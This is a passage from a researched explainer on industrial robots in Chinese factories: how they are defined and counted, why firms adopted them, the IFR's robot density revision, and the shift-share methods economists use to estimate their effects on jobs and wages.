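# Industrial robots in Chinese manufacturing and their measured effects on jobs and wages

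## What is an industrial robot, and how can it change jobs and pay?

An industrial robot is a programmable machine, usually a jointed arm, that factories use to weld, lift, paint and assemble. Chinese factories now install more than half of the world's new industrial robots each year. In 2025 they installed 354,000, or 59%, according to Xinhua's *China remains world's largest industrial robot market* (2026). Many of these robots do work that people used to do, and since the late 2010s economists have tried to measure the effects on Chinese workers' jobs and wages. Their best evidence on individual workers covers 2010 to 2016, before most of the build-up. *The Rise of Robots in China* (Cheng, Jia and colleagues, 2019) puts the number of industrial robots in use in the country in 2016 at 339,970. That is about a sixth of the 2,027,000 in use in 2024, according to *China Tops World Record of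 2 Million Factory Robots* (2025) by the International Federation of Robotics (IFR), the industry body whose surveys of robot suppliers provide most robot statistics.

### Four ways to make a weld

Spot welding joins the pressed steel sheets of a car body. Two copper electrodes pinch the sheets together, and a burst of current melts a small spot where the sheets meet. A car body needs thousands of these spots.

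A worker can weld a car's floor panel by hand, moving a heavy welding gun from one spot to the next. A carmaker with large volumes can instead build a dedicated machine that makes all the welds at once, using dozens of guns arranged to fit one panel. The machine is fast but works only for that panel. A robot arm carries a single gun and follows a program. When the car model changes, technicians write a new program, and if the line no longer needs welds, they can replace the gun with a gripper.

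That flexibility is the core of the formal definition. ISO's *Robotics — Vocabulary* (2021), the international standard, requires an industrial robot to be an automatically controlled, reprogrammable, multipurpose manipulator with at least three programmable axes. Müller (2025) explains these terms in *World Robotics 2025*, the IFR's statistical yearbook. "Automatically controlled" means that the arm follows a task program rather than a person using a joystick. "Reprogrammable" means that people can change its motions without altering the mechanism. "Multipurpose" means that they can adapt it to a different application, even if that takes some physical alteration. The manipulator is the arm, without the welding gun, and the axes are the directions in which it moves.

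The IFR follows this definition closely, so its data leave out a good deal of automation. They exclude dedicated equipment, such as loaders that serve a single machine tool and assembly machines that put components on circuit boards, which can also replace workers. If an arm rides on a mobile platform, the IFR counts the arm as an industrial robot and the platform as a service robot.

Software alone is not an industrial robot, because ISO defines a robot as a "programmed actuated mechanism", meaning a machine that moves. A program can choose the order of the welds or check photographs of the finished seams, but it cannot make the welds. A program that drafts invoices can take over office work without being counted in robot statistics.

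The last option for making the weld is a humanoid robot. IFR's *Humanoid Robots* (2025) describes a machine with a human-like body, typically two arms, two legs, a torso and a head, that can work in unmodified surroundings designed for people. In principle, it could pick up the hand-held gun and stand where the welder stood. An ordinary robot arm needs a mounting, and usually a fixture that holds each panel in the same place every time.

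Humanoid robots are at an early stage in factories. *"Cyber Workers" Building Cars* (Gasgoo, 2026) reports that they succeed 98% of the time at a station for self-tapping nuts in Xiaomi's car plant, one percentage point below human workers. *China's humanoid robots face their real test on the factory floor* (Xinhua, 2026) describes them entering plants one station and one repetitive task at a time. Output is growing fast, and *China's H1 humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 units* (Tao and Zhang, 2026) cites an industry report for that half-year total. Not necessarily all of those machines do factory work, and in May 2026 the IFR still expected no mass adoption of humanoids as general factory helpers in the near or medium term. The worker data that ends in 2016 predates these developments.

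### Tasks, and who does them

Economists who study robots mostly use a framework that *Automation and New Tasks* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2019) sets out in its simplest form. The framework treats production as a list of tasks. Making a shirt, for example, takes design, spinning, weaving and dyeing, as well as accounting, transport and sales. A firm assigns each task to either labour or capital (machines and software), and automation moves a task from labour to capital. In older models, technology made all workers, or all machines, somewhat more productive at everything they did. That describes a welding robot poorly, because the robot does not make the welder any better at welding.

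When robots take over welding at a carmaker, the firm needs fewer people for each car. This displacement effect always lowers labour's share of the value the firm adds. Robots also cut the firm's costs. If it then lowers its price and sells more cars, it needs more people for tasks that robots do not do, such as final assembly, maintenance and sales. This productivity effect can also reach other firms, because customers who pay less for cars have more to spend on other products.

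Acemoglu and Restrepo also argue that technology creates new tasks in which people have an advantage over machines. In the 19th century, these included the work of engineers, machinists and railway conductors. With robots, they include programming and maintaining the arms. New tasks always raise the demand for labour in this framework, but nothing guarantees that they will appear at the same time or in the same town as the robots, or that a former welder will be able to do them.

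A firm's wage bill equals its value added multiplied by labour's share of it. Automation raises value added but lowers labour's share, so the wage bill can rise or fall, and there is no general theoretical reason for one change to outweigh the other. The framework also does not determine how a change in the wage bill is split between jobs and pay, which depends on how easily workers move between employers and how wages are set. Falling wages in one study and falling employment in another may therefore reflect the same drop in demand for labour.

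The theory does suggest when automation is likely to hurt workers. The productivity effect is proportional to the cost that the firm saves, so a machine only slightly cheaper than the people it replaces displaces just as many of them but barely lowers prices. Acemoglu and Restrepo call these "so-so technologies" and think they threaten workers more than brilliant ones do. By the same logic, automation should help workers more where labour is scarce and expensive, which is how they explain the seemingly better effects of robots in ageing countries such as Germany and Japan. China is harder to classify. Cheng and colleagues cite an estimate that an hour of Chinese manufacturing labour cost $3.30 in 2015, which was more than in Vietnam or India but still a low wage for a firm to save.

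New work has sometimes made up for the labour demand lost to automation, but not always. American farms mechanised quickly between 1850 and 1870, and labour's share of farm income fell from 33% to 17%. Total demand for labour still rose, because work moved into factories, which needed more labour per dollar of output. Acemoglu and Restrepo estimate that displacement cut American labour demand by 0.48% a year from 1947 to 1987, while new tasks added back 0.47%. From 1987 to 2017, displacement cut it by 0.7% a year and new tasks added back only 0.35%. The researchers infer these figures from changes in each industry's labour share that wages and capital costs cannot explain, so the figures would also include the effects of anything else that moved the share, such as growing market power.

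### A firm with 100 workers

A hypothetical firm illustrates the trade-off. It has 100 workers and sells 100 units a week, and wages make up half of its costs. Robots then take over the work of 30 people. The firm saves 15% of the old unit cost in wages and spends 5% of it on robots, so unit cost falls by 10%. The firm passes on the whole saving, so its price also falls by 10%.

The firm's employment then depends on how much more customers buy at the lower price. Each unit now takes 0.7 of a worker, so if a 1% price cut raises sales by *e* per cent, the firm ends up with about 100 × 0.7 × (1/0.9)^*e* workers. If *e* is 2, sales rise to 123 units and the firm employs about 86 people. If *e* is 5, sales rise to 169 units and it employs about 118. To get back to 100 workers, it has to sell 43% more than before, which requires an *e* of about 3.4.

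The break-even point depends heavily on how much the robots save. If they cut the firm's costs by only 2%, customers would have to be about five times as responsive, with *e* near 18, which would be rare. If the robots cut the price by 20%, an *e* of 1.6 is enough. If the owners keep the whole saving as profit, sales do not change and the firm stays at 70 workers.

An *e* of 5 is plausible for a single firm, because buyers can switch to it from very similar products. But some of the 69 extra units it sold are units that its rivals no longer sell. If the rivals have no robots, still need one worker per unit, and lose 40 units of sales, they cut 40 workers while the robot-using firm adds 18, so the industry loses 22 jobs. In this example, the industry loses jobs once more than about a quarter of the extra sales come from rivals, even though the firm with the robots is hiring.

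If the rivals buy the same robots, no firm takes sales from another, and the industry's sales grow only by the extra amount people buy at a 10% lower price. If people buy about 1% more for each 1% cut in price, the industry keeps 78 of every 100 jobs. Exports complicate this for China because some of the rivals that cut jobs may be in other countries.

### Prefectures, hukou and unions

In China these adjustments run through a few institutions that differ from those in the countries where economists first studied robots.

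A prefecture is the administrative division below the province. English-language papers usually call it a "city", but it includes the surrounding counties and their farmland. Economists treat it as a local labour market, the area within which people look for work. *How Do Workers Adjust to Robots?* (Giuntella, Lu and Wang, 2024) uses a national survey that covered 127 of these cities in 2010. On average, they had about 8 million people, just under half of them urban, with 41% of workers in agriculture and 15% in manufacturing. Prefectures also specialise in different industries, which makes it possible to compare them. When Cheng and colleagues surveyed manufacturers around 2015, over 20% of the sampled firms used robots in Huizhou, an electronics centre in Guangdong province, compared with none in Qianjiang, a garment and leather district in Hubei province.

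Hukou is China's household registration system. Every citizen has a registered home, and access to public schools, health insurance and other services depends heavily on it. A great many people with a rural hukou have taken factory jobs in distant cities without gaining the full rights of residents there. Chinese manufacturing employed 62 million people in 2005 and 103 million in 2016, and Cheng and colleagues name the movement of rural workers into urban factories as an important reason for the growth. This migration makes job losses harder to count. A welder from a village in another province who loses a job in Huizhou may go home or try another city, so the loss may not show up as unemployment in Huizhou.

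About 60% of the firms that Cheng and colleagues surveyed had a union, but these unions lack independence and play no critical part in wage bargaining. In the invented firm above, an independent union would have a say in how much of the 10% saving goes to customers, owners or pay, and in whether the 30 welders get retraining. Chinese workers mostly have to choose between staying and leaving, and Cheng and colleagues think the weakness of the unions may be part of why workers tolerated robots so readily.

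### Worker, firm, city, country

The measured effect of the same robots depends on whose jobs a researcher counts. In the case where the firm grew to 118 people, it gained 18 jobs. A study that followed the welders might still find 30 people out of work, because the 48 people the firm hired for other tasks need not include them. The prefecture's total depends on where the firm's rivals are. If they are in the same prefecture, their 40 lost jobs more than cancel the gain. If they are in another province, the prefecture's total includes only the gain. A national total would include all of these changes, along with the jobs created when customers spend the money they save on something else, but researchers cannot observe a China without robots to compare it with.

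Research on other countries shows the same pattern. Giuntella and colleagues cite Koch and colleagues (2021), who found that robots led to net job creation in Spanish manufacturing firms, and an earlier study by Acemoglu and Restrepo, which compared local areas in the United States and found large losses of employment and pay. For Germany, Dauth and colleagues (2021) attributed 23% of the decline in manufacturing jobs over two decades to robots. Some of the disagreement may come from differences between the countries. Some would remain even if the countries were identical, because a local total includes the workers of firms that lost business to robot users, while a comparison of firms can count that lost business as the robot users' success.

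## How many robots do China's factories use, and why did firms buy them?

Suppliers sold 380 industrial robots in China in 2000 and installed 354,000 there in 2025. The table below shows the growth between those years. The figures up to 2016 are IFR data that Cheng and colleagues reproduce. The 2024 figures are from Müller, and the 2025 figures are from IFR's *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*, published in September 2026.

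| Year | New industrial robots in China | Share of world total |
|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 380 | 0.4% |
| 2005 | 4,500 | 3.7% |
| 2010 | 15,000 | 12.4% |
| 2013 | 36,600 | 20.5% |
| 2016 | 87,000 | 29.6% |
| 2024 | 295,000 | 54% |
| 2025 | 354,000 | 59% |

China has been the largest market for industrial robots since 2013. The United States, now the second largest, installed almost 38,500 robots in 2025, about a ninth of China's number. The number of robots in use in China, which the IFR calls the operational stock, grew by 38% a year from 2005 to 2016. It overtook Japan's in 2016, passed one million in 2021 and reached 2,027,000 in 2024, 43% of the world's stock.

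The IFR expects the Chinese market to grow by 5% to 10% a year until 2029, which would mean 430,000 to 520,000 new robots that year. The federation has an interest in optimistic forecasts. Popa (2026), in *'Europe is moving ahead more slowly'*, notes that its members include robot makers and that its president is a vice president at one of them, Teradyne Robotics. However, the federation's last forecast was too low. In 2025 Müller thought the Chinese market could grow by about 10%, and it grew by 20%.

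### How the IFR counts robots

Most major robot suppliers tell the International Federation of Robotics (IFR) each year how many robots they installed, by country, industry and type of work, and national trade associations fill in figures for companies that do not report. Some suppliers count shipments instead of installations, so a robot may be counted in the wrong year if it sits in a warehouse, or in the wrong country if a reseller sends it abroad without the maker knowing.

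The IFR gets its data on Chinese brands from the Chinese Robot Industry Alliance, which has supplied data since 2013 and, for legal reasons, can report only on its own members. The number of robots sold in China rose by 59% in 2013, and some of that increase may reflect better coverage of local makers.

The industry figures also have gaps. To protect confidential sales data, the IFR does not publish any number that is based on fewer than four observations. It moves those robots into an "unspecified" category and shows a zero where they would have been. In 2024 it had no customer industry for 14% of the robots installed worldwide. These gaps matter for studies of workers because many such studies estimate the number of robots in a city from national figures for each industry.

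Nobody counts the robots actually in use. For every country except Japan, which reports its own figure, the IFR assumes that each robot works for exactly 12 years. China's stock at the end of 2024 is therefore the sum of its installations from 2013 to 2024. Adding the 354,000 robots for 2025 and removing the 36,600 sold in 2013 gives a 2025 stock of about 2.34 million. This estimate uses the IFR's method but is not the IFR's own figure. The same calculation for the whole world gives 5.09 million, which agrees with the 5 million that the IFR reports.

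By this estimate, more than 90% of the robots in Chinese factories at the end of 2025 arrived after 2016, the last year covered by the best worker data.

The 12-year assumption is rough. Müller describes a study from 2000 that suggested robots last closer to 15 years. That would make China's 2024 stock only 3% larger, because suppliers sold only about 61,000 robots there from 2010 to 2012. Shorter lifespans would matter much more. Müller expects low-cost robots, a recent trend, to last less than five years. China's stock has grown by about 21% a year since 2019, which implies a stock of about 780,000 that year, so at least 1.2 million of the robots in the 2024 total were no more than five years old. Even if no robot lasted longer than five years, China would still have had far more at work than any other country.

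### Which factories buy them, and from whom

In 2016 carmakers had 44.5% of the robots in Chinese manufacturing and electronics makers had 24.7%. Those two industries also led in Japan, the United States, South Korea and Germany, and Cheng and colleagues conclude that the mix of industries using robots in China does not differ systematically from theirs. China had become the largest car producer in 2008 and made over 70% of the world's computers and electronics, so part of its robot boom came from the growth of industries that also use many robots in other countries.

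Firms also began using robots for more kinds of work. The top four applications made up 75% of the Chinese market in 2005, when handling parts and loading machines led the list, and 54% in 2015.

The table shows where new robots have gone since then. The 2024 figures are from the IFR and most of the 2025 figures are from Xinhua. The 2025 figures for food and textiles are the 2024 figures reduced by the percentages that Popa reports.

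| Industry | Installed in 2024 | Installed in 2025 | Chinese brands' share, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electrical and electronics | 83,000 | 96,400 | 59% |
| Automotive | 57,200 | 78,900 | 31% |
| Metal and machinery | 54,600 | 78,700 | 90% |
| Food and beverages | 8,900 | about 5,600 | 80% |
| Textiles, leather and clothing | 5,700 | about 460 | 100% |
| All industries | 295,000 | 354,000 | 57% |

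Metal and machinery firms now buy about as many robots as carmakers. Demand in the smaller industries is erratic. Textile and clothing factories bought 29% more robots in 2024 and then 92% fewer in 2025. That swing looks more like a few large orders, or a change in how suppliers classified their customers, than steady automation of sewing. Garment factories employ a great many people but use almost no robots, which limits how many factory workers robots can have displaced.

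Chinese brands' share of their home market rose from 30% in 2020 to 57% in 2024, according to the IFR's *China Makes AI-powered Robots Core of National Strategy* (2026). It fell to 55% in 2025, when foreign brands' sales grew by 27% and Chinese brands' sales by 15%. The same release gives the Chinese share in metal and machinery as 85%, but the IFR's earlier release gave 90%, so the shares for single industries are only approximate.

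Foreign companies build robots in China, although China Daily's *Chinese factories embrace robot-driven production* (2026) describes foreign brands' sales as imports. These companies made 71% of the 131,000 robots produced in China in 2017. The workers who assemble robots in China also have manufacturing jobs, and a count of the welders and packers whom robots displaced would miss those jobs.

### Two figures for robot density

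Robot density, the number of industrial robots per 10,000 people employed in manufacturing, is the usual measure for comparing countries of different sizes. By this measure, China looked more automated than the United States or Germany until 2026. The IFR put China's density at 470 in 2023, against 295 in the United States. Scheuter (2025), in the *Foreword* to the IFR's yearbook, put China's 2024 figure at 567, the third highest in the world.

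In April 2026 the federation cut the 2024 figure to 166. In IFR's *Robot Density Surges in Europe, Asia, and Americas*, China ranks 22nd. South Korea leads with 1,220, Germany has 449, Japan 446 and the United States 307. The number of robots had not changed. The IFR had changed the number of workers, and dividing the stock by the density shows by how much:

- 1,760,000 robots in 2023, at 470 per 10,000 workers, imply about 37 million workers.
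- 2,027,000 robots in 2024, at 567 per 10,000, imply about 36 million.
- The same 2,027,000 robots, at 166 per 10,000, imply about 122 million.

In *China's Robot Density is Overstated*, the Substack author ameliakmichael had already traced the low numbers to a series in China's statistical yearbook. The series covers "urban non-private units", a category that dates from the command economy and leaves out private and rural companies. It showed 35,778,000 manufacturing employees in 2023. Dividing the 2024 stock of robots by that number gives 567 robots per 10,000 employees, so the IFR appears to have divided the 2024 stock by a 2023 count that included only a minority of manufacturing workers.

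China's 2023 economic census counted 105 million manufacturing employees in all types of firm, plus 18 million self-employed people. The total of 123 million is very close to the 122 million implied by the IFR's new robot density. This suggests that the IFR now includes the self-employed, but it cites only "updated labor market data" from the National Bureau of Statistics and doesn't name the series. Counting only the census's employees would give a density of 193 robots per 10,000 workers.

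ameliakmichael had independently arrived at 167, which looks like a confirmation of the IFR's 166. The near-agreement is partly luck, because the 167 divides the smaller 2023 stock of robots by the 105 million employees. Both calculations still put China well below the United States.

The IFR reports that robot density rose by 17% in 2024 on its new basis, to 166 robots per 10,000 manufacturing workers. The comparable figure for 2023 is therefore about 142, not the 470 reported on the old basis. In 2016, China had 340,000 robots in use and, by Cheng and colleagues' count, 103 million manufacturing workers, or about 33 robots per 10,000 workers. The studies that follow workers up to 2016 therefore cover a manufacturing sector with roughly one robot for every 300 workers, compared with one for every 60 in 2024.

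### Why firms bought them

The usual explanation for why firms bought robots is that Chinese labour stopped being cheap. Real wages in urban manufacturing almost tripled from 2005 to 2016, rising by 9.7% a year. Higher wages mean that a robot pays for itself sooner. If a robot's only benefit was the wages it saved, one that took ten years to pay for itself at 2005 wages would take less than four at 2016 wages, even at the same price.

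The supply of workers was also tightening. Growth in China's working-age population peaked at 17.7 million people in 2003 and then slowed, and in 2015 that population began to shrink. Robot sales rose sharply over the same years. Cheng and colleagues point out how closely the dates match, but that is weak evidence that one trend caused the other, and manufacturing employment was still growing for most of the period.

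That growth fits better with a shortage of people willing to do factory work than with a shortage of people overall. Universities expanded very quickly from 1999 to 2009, and the share of the labour force with a college education rose from 6.6% in 2005 to 18.1% in 2016. In manufacturing, it rose only from 7.6% to 15.8%. Cheng and colleagues take this as a sign that factories had trouble attracting graduates.

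Factories also had trouble keeping the workers they hired. In Cheng and colleagues' survey, an average of 31% of a firm's workforce left voluntarily each year, and another 13% left involuntarily. At that rate, about 50 people would quit each year at a factory with 160 workers, the median size in the survey, and the firm would have to recruit and train replacements. When the researchers asked workers why they had left their previous job, 61% said they had found a better one or wanted to look for one. Only 2% cited staff cuts, and 14% said the firm had closed or restructured. Robots reduce the number of workers a firm has to replace, so one can be worth buying even where its running costs are no lower than a wage.

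### Targets and subsidies

The Chinese government also promoted robots. In 2013 the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology called for three to five world-leading robot companies and a density of 100 robots per 10,000 workers. In 2015 the State Council, China's cabinet, launched Made in China 2025, an industrial plan that set targets of a density of 150 and an output of 100,000 robots a year by 2020. Under a robotics plan for 2016 to 2020, the 100,000 robots were to use domestic technology.

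China produced 131,000 robots in 2017, beating the overall output goal three years early, but Chinese-owned firms made only 37,800 of them. The density goal is harder to assess because officials set it when the reported density was about 50, a figure that must have been based on a narrow count of workers. By the IFR's current workforce count, China did not pass 150 until 2024.

Most of the support came as subsidies, though Cheng and colleagues found no systematic data on their size. They cite a press report that Guangdong province put together a $150 billion fund in 2015 to encourage automation and robotics. Robot makers also received subsidies, which accounted for 40% of the net profits of four listed Chinese robotics firms in 2016. The number of registered firms with "robotics" in their names rose from 221 in 2005 to 6,478 in 2015. Subsidies to robot makers can lower the price of robots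 even for factories that never apply for a subsidy themselves.

Dongguan, a manufacturing city in Guangdong, went further than most and paid firms to replace workers with robots. *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's newspaper, reported that 1,262 firms had applied by the end of 2015, invested over 10 billion yuan and cut 71,000 jobs. The deputy mayor nevertheless denied that robots cause unemployment, saying that more than 75% of the participating firms had kept or increased their workforce. Both claims could be true if firms moved people to other tasks, or if the remaining firms made most of the cuts. However, the figures come from officials defending their own programme, and the article does not cover what happened to the workers who left.

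The 15th Five-Year Plan, for 2026 to 2030, continues the policy with a new emphasis on AI research for physical uses, with robots as a main driver of growth. Thousands of regional and sectoral plans must now align with the plan. The IFR's president, Jane Heffner, credits China's success to the national robotics strategy that began ten years ago.

The boom in robot sales began before Made in China 2025, so the strategy probably gets too much credit for it. China was already the world's largest robot market in 2013, two years before the strategy. Sales grew by about 36% a year from 2010 to 2015 and by about 16% a year from 2016 to 2024. This slowdown does not show that the policy failed, because growth usually slows as a market gets larger.

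### Which firms had robots in 2015

The best evidence on why some factories bought robots and others did not comes from the China Employer-Employee Survey (CEES), which Hong Cheng and Hongbin Li started with two colleagues in 2015. For the 2016 round, the researchers sampled 20 districts in each of two provinces, coastal Guangdong and inland Hubei, and then sampled firms within each district. Of 1,326 eligible manufacturers, 1,115 (84%) responded, answering questions about 2015. The two provinces had about a quarter of China's manufacturing workers.

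Of these firms, 8.6% (about 96) used robots, and 15% of the users (about 14) had received a subsidy for them, so the patterns below rest on a small group. The 8.6% probably overstates how common robots were, because large employers were more likely both to be sampled and to have robots. The distribution across industries looks reliable, with a correlation of 0.97 between the survey and the IFR's data.

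Industry and province together explained only 9% of the variation in which firms used robots, so Cheng and colleagues looked at other characteristics. The table shows the difference in the probability of using robots, in percentage points, between firms one standard deviation apart on a characteristic, roughly the gap between a typical firm and a fairly high one. For ownership and party membership, it compares firms with and without the characteristic. Standard errors are in brackets, and an estimate less than about twice its standard error could easily be due to chance.

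| Firm characteristic | Considered alone | Considered with all the others |
|---|---|---|
| Number of workers | +8.3 (1.0) | +3.9 (2.0) |
| Assets per worker | +3.7 (0.8) | +2.2 (0.9) |
| Average wage | +3.1 (1.4) | +2.3 (1.5) |
| Voluntary turnover | +2.7 (1.3) | +2.7 (1.3) |
| Manual tasks | +1.5 (0.7) | +1.3 (0.8) |
| Routine tasks | +0.6 (0.7) | 0.0 (0.8) |
| Sales growth | +1.1 (0.6) | +1.1 (0.6) |
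| Chief executive in the Communist Party | +2.4 (1.8) | +4.8 (2.0) |
| State-owned firm | −4.2 (2.5) | −2.3 (2.7) |

In the first column, the researchers compare firms within the same province and industry, and below the first two rows they also hold size and assets per worker constant. Size matters most in that column. A large factory makes enough of each product to use a robot fully and can more easily afford engineers to program it. The wage result supports the labour-cost explanation, since 3.1 points is a lot when only 8.6% of firms had robots, but it weakens more than the voluntary turnover result when the comparison includes the other characteristics.

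Robots were more common where workers did manual tasks, but not where they did routine ones. This is surprising because economists usually expect machines to take over routine work. Cheng and colleagues suggest that robots had taken on dirty, heavy and unhealthy jobs but could not yet do delicate repetitive work at a reasonable cost.

The researchers also ran the comparison for spending on all machinery. Firms with higher wages spent clearly more on machinery but not clearly more on robots. Firms whose chief executives were party members spent more on robots but not on other machines, possibly because well-connected managers had better access to robot funding or felt more obliged to follow the government's priorities. But state-owned firms, which should feel that pressure most, were if anything less likely to have robots.

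These are all correlations from a single year, and in several of them the causation could be reversed. For example, high wages might lead a firm to buy robots, but a firm that already has robots might also pay higher wages because it employs technicians to run them. Separating the two explanations requires a change in labour costs that comes from outside the firm, such as a rise in the local minimum wage, which Freeman and co-authors have studied.

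The turnover result is open to a similar doubt. Cheng and colleagues found no link between robots and involuntary departures, and they infer that robots had displaced few workers. But a firm where 31% of staff quit each year can eliminate a large share of its jobs without dismissing anyone, by not replacing those who leave. In the invented firm of 100 workers from the previous section, all 30 welders could be gone within a year, and a survey would record no layoffs. The workers who lose out are the ones the firm would otherwise have hired, and they do not appear in its records.

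### Why adopters are hard to compare with other firms

The firms that had robots in 2015 were larger than others in their industry, had more capital per worker and paid somewhat more, and a larger share of their workers quit. Their sales may also have been growing faster, but the evidence for this is weaker. At least some of these differences probably existed before the firms bought robots, so a simple comparison of employment in firms with and without robots would mix these differences with the effect of the robots.

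Comparing firms that bought robots with firms that did not can overstate or understate the robots' effect on jobs. Suppose an electronics firm wins a large order, buys 20 robots to meet it and hires 50 people, while a rival with no new order does neither. Comparing the two would make it look as if the robots created the 50 jobs, when the order did. Now suppose a furniture maker cannot find enough painters, its workforce shrinks by 50 and it buys robots to fill the gap. The robots would appear to have caused the loss, although without them the firm might have had to turn away work and shrink further. Chinese firms bought robots for both reasons, so even the direction of the overall error is uncertain.

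## How can a study separate the effect of robots from everything else?

Robots were one of several big changes in Chinese factories between 2010 and 2016, the years with the best data on individual workers. The number of robots installed each year rose about sixfold. Wages kept climbing, and local governments started paying firms to automate. Meanwhile the export boom ended. Manufacturing exports grew by 30% in 2010 and shrank by 7% in 2016, as Ma, Yu and Zhang (2025) calculate in *Can Robotization Save Jobs from Slowbalization?*

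Any of these changes could affect employment in a city that was also gaining robots. If an electronics city lost foreign orders and bought robots in the same years, a simple comparison would wrongly attribute the job losses caused by the drop in orders to the robots.

Assigning robots to cities at random would separate their effect from other influences on jobs and wages. Economists cannot do this, so they look for differences in robot use that arose for reasons unrelated to those influences.

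### Estimating a city's robots

The IFR's figures stop at the level of countries and industries, so they do not show how many robots each Chinese city has. Giuntella and colleagues estimate it with a method that they adapt from Acemoglu and Restrepo (2020), in *Robots and Jobs*, a study of the United States. The result is the city's robot exposure:

exposure = the sum, over all industries, of (the industry's share of the city's workers in 2000) × (the industry's robots nationwide ÷ its thousands of workers nationwide in 2000)

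The table works this out for two invented cities. Everyone outside the three industries works where there are no robots.

| Industry | Robots per 1,000 workers, nationwide | Share of City A's workers | Adds to A's exposure | Share of City B's workers | Adds to B's exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cars | 30 | 5% | 1.5 | 0% | 0 |
| Electronics | 10 | 20% | 2.0 | 2% | 0.2 |
| Garments | 0.1 | 5% | 0.005 | 20% | 0.02 |
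| Total exposure | | | about 3.5 | | about 0.2 |

The two cities have fairly similar shares of workers in these industries, 30% and 22%, but City A's exposure is 16 times City B's.

Exposure is a prediction that assumes every electronics worker in China works alongside the same number of robots, so it is too high for a city whose electronics factories assemble by hand. It also uses the size of the workforce in 2000 for every year. If the car industry has doubled its workforce since then, a figure of 30 robots per 1,000 workers means 15 per 1,000 current workers. Economists accept this because robots could have affected the later workforce figures. If robots had replaced many car workers in a city by 2016, the 2016 figures would make that city look less exposed than it was.

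A study can then compare changes over time. Suppose that between two surveys exposure rises from 0.9 to 3.5 robots per 1,000 workers in City A and from 0.05 to 0.2 in City B. The share of people with jobs falls from 82% to 76% in City A and from 82% to 80% in City B. City A's share falls by 4 percentage points more and its exposure rises by about 2.5 more, which gives an effect of about 1.6 points for each extra robot per 1,000 workers. This comparison removes the effect of anything that hit both cities equally, such as a national slowdown.

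Giuntella and colleagues make this kind of comparison with the China Family Panel Studies (CFPS), a national survey that interviews the same people every two years. Following the same 7,098 workers also lets them remove the effect of lasting differences between people, such as talent.

### Borrowing Europe's robots

Exposure still reflects things that happened in China. The number of robots in electronics might jump because the government subsidised them, or because wages rose in the cities where electronics factories cluster, and either change could affect jobs there directly. To remove these influences, Giuntella and colleagues use a shift-share instrument. The "shares" are each city's industry shares in 2000, and the "shifts" are changes in robot use in other countries. The calculation has four steps:

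1. Take each city's industry shares from the 2000 census, as before.
2. Replace China's robots per 1,000 workers in each industry with the average for nine European countries in the same year.
3. Multiply and add up. If European factories had 60 robots per 1,000 workers in cars, 8 in electronics and 0.5 in garments, the European version of exposure would be about 4.6 for City A and 0.26 for City B.
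4. Use the European version to predict each city's Chinese exposure, and relate workers' jobs and pay only to the predicted part.

The reasoning is that robots became cheaper and more capable everywhere, and industries whose tasks suited them bought them in both Sweden and China. A Swedish carmaker does not respond to subsidies in Guangdong or wages in Huizhou, so the predicted part should exclude those influences.

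This method works only if European robot use predicts Chinese robot use well. Economists check this with a statistic that, by a common rule of thumb, should be at least 10. In Giuntella and colleagues' data, it is 269 for employment but only 12.4 for earnings, which they could study only up to 2014. The earnings results therefore need more caution.

European robots must also affect Chinese workers only through robots in China. No test can prove this, and trade gives two reasons to doubt it. European electronics makers may have automated because of Chinese competition, in which case the instrument would partly reflect China's own export boom. European robots may also have taken work away from Chinese exporters. Faber (2019), in *Robots and reshoring*, found that robots in American factories eliminated about 2 million jobs in Mexico in this way. China sells to a wider range of countries than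 Mexico does, so the effect on China is probably weaker, but it would still make China's own robots look more harmful than they were.

### When one industry dominates

Borusyak, Hull and Jaravel (2024), in *A Practical Guide to Shift-Share Instruments*, describe two ways to defend such a study. One is to argue that, without robots, jobs and wages in cities with many electronics workers would have followed the same path as in other cities. They do not find this plausible for studies of robots, because a city with many electronics workers is exposed to everything that affects the electronics industry. For example, a well-known study of how Chinese imports affected American jobs uses almost the same shares of workers in each industry to measure exposure to imports.

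The other defence is that robots spread across industries more or less at random. The industry shares then don't bias the estimate, because a city that specialises in electronics is as likely to have high robot adoption as low. But this needs many industries, because chance differences may not average out across a few. Acemoglu and Restrepo had 19, and most of them use hardly any robots. In the cross-country data in *Robots at work*, the gap in robot adoption between the median and the 95th percentile is almost 90 times the gap between the 5th percentile and the median.

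A shift-share estimate is a weighted average of the estimates each industry would give on its own, and economists call the weights Rotemberg weights. Suppose electronics has 60% of the weight and gives an effect of −3 points, while the other industries together give −1. The overall estimate is −2.2. If a slump in phone exports caused 2 of the 3 points in electronics, the true effect of robots is −1, less than half the estimate.

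In the American study, the car industry has between 50% and 90% of the weight, so Acemoglu and Restrepo measured the effect of car-industry robots separately from that of all other robots. An extra robot per 1,000 workers lowered the share of people with jobs by 0.46 percentage points in the car industry and by 0.37 in other industries, a difference that could easily be chance. In China, electronics has the largest weight. Giuntella and colleagues recalculated exposure without electronics and then without cars, and also allowed cities with many electronics workers to follow their own trend. Their results stayed similar each time.

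A single average can also mislead if robots have different effects in different places, and *Shift-Share Designs in Political Science* (2026) lists this as a weakness of both defences. A robot that welds car bodies may replace more people than one that moves circuit boards. The Chinese estimate gives more weight to the effects of robots in electronics cities.

### Exports and earlier trends

Leaving out one industry does not help if a shock hit all factories at once, as the export slowdown may have done. Cities with more manufacturing almost automatically have higher exposure to robots, so a general factory slump would look like an effect of robots. Giuntella and colleagues account for each city's imports, exports and foreign investment, and their results barely change. This check is reassuring but imperfect, because robots may have changed how much a city exported.

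A more direct safeguard is to compare only cities with similar shares of manufacturing jobs, as Acemoglu and Restrepo do in their main estimates. Giuntella and colleagues publish checks that account for differences in population, education, urbanisation and migration, but they do not list manufacturing's share among them.

Acemoglu and Restrepo also had data from before the robots arrived, and found that areas with high exposure after 1993 had followed much the same employment trend as other areas from 1970 to 1990. The CFPS began in 2010, so Giuntella and colleagues could not run the same test on their workers. Instead, they rebuilt the instrument with industry shares from 1982, long before the robot boom, and again found similar effects.

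The usual calculation can also overstate how certain the results are, because it treats cities with similar industries as separate pieces of evidence. Two electronics cities in different provinces have nearly the same exposure to robots, and a bad year for electronics hurts both. Borusyak and colleagues recommend using standard errors that account for this, or running the analysis by industry instead of by city. Giuntella and colleagues tried both and largely confirmed their findings. Acemoglu and Restrepo also found that a correction of this kind made no systematic difference.

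### The American estimates and their critics

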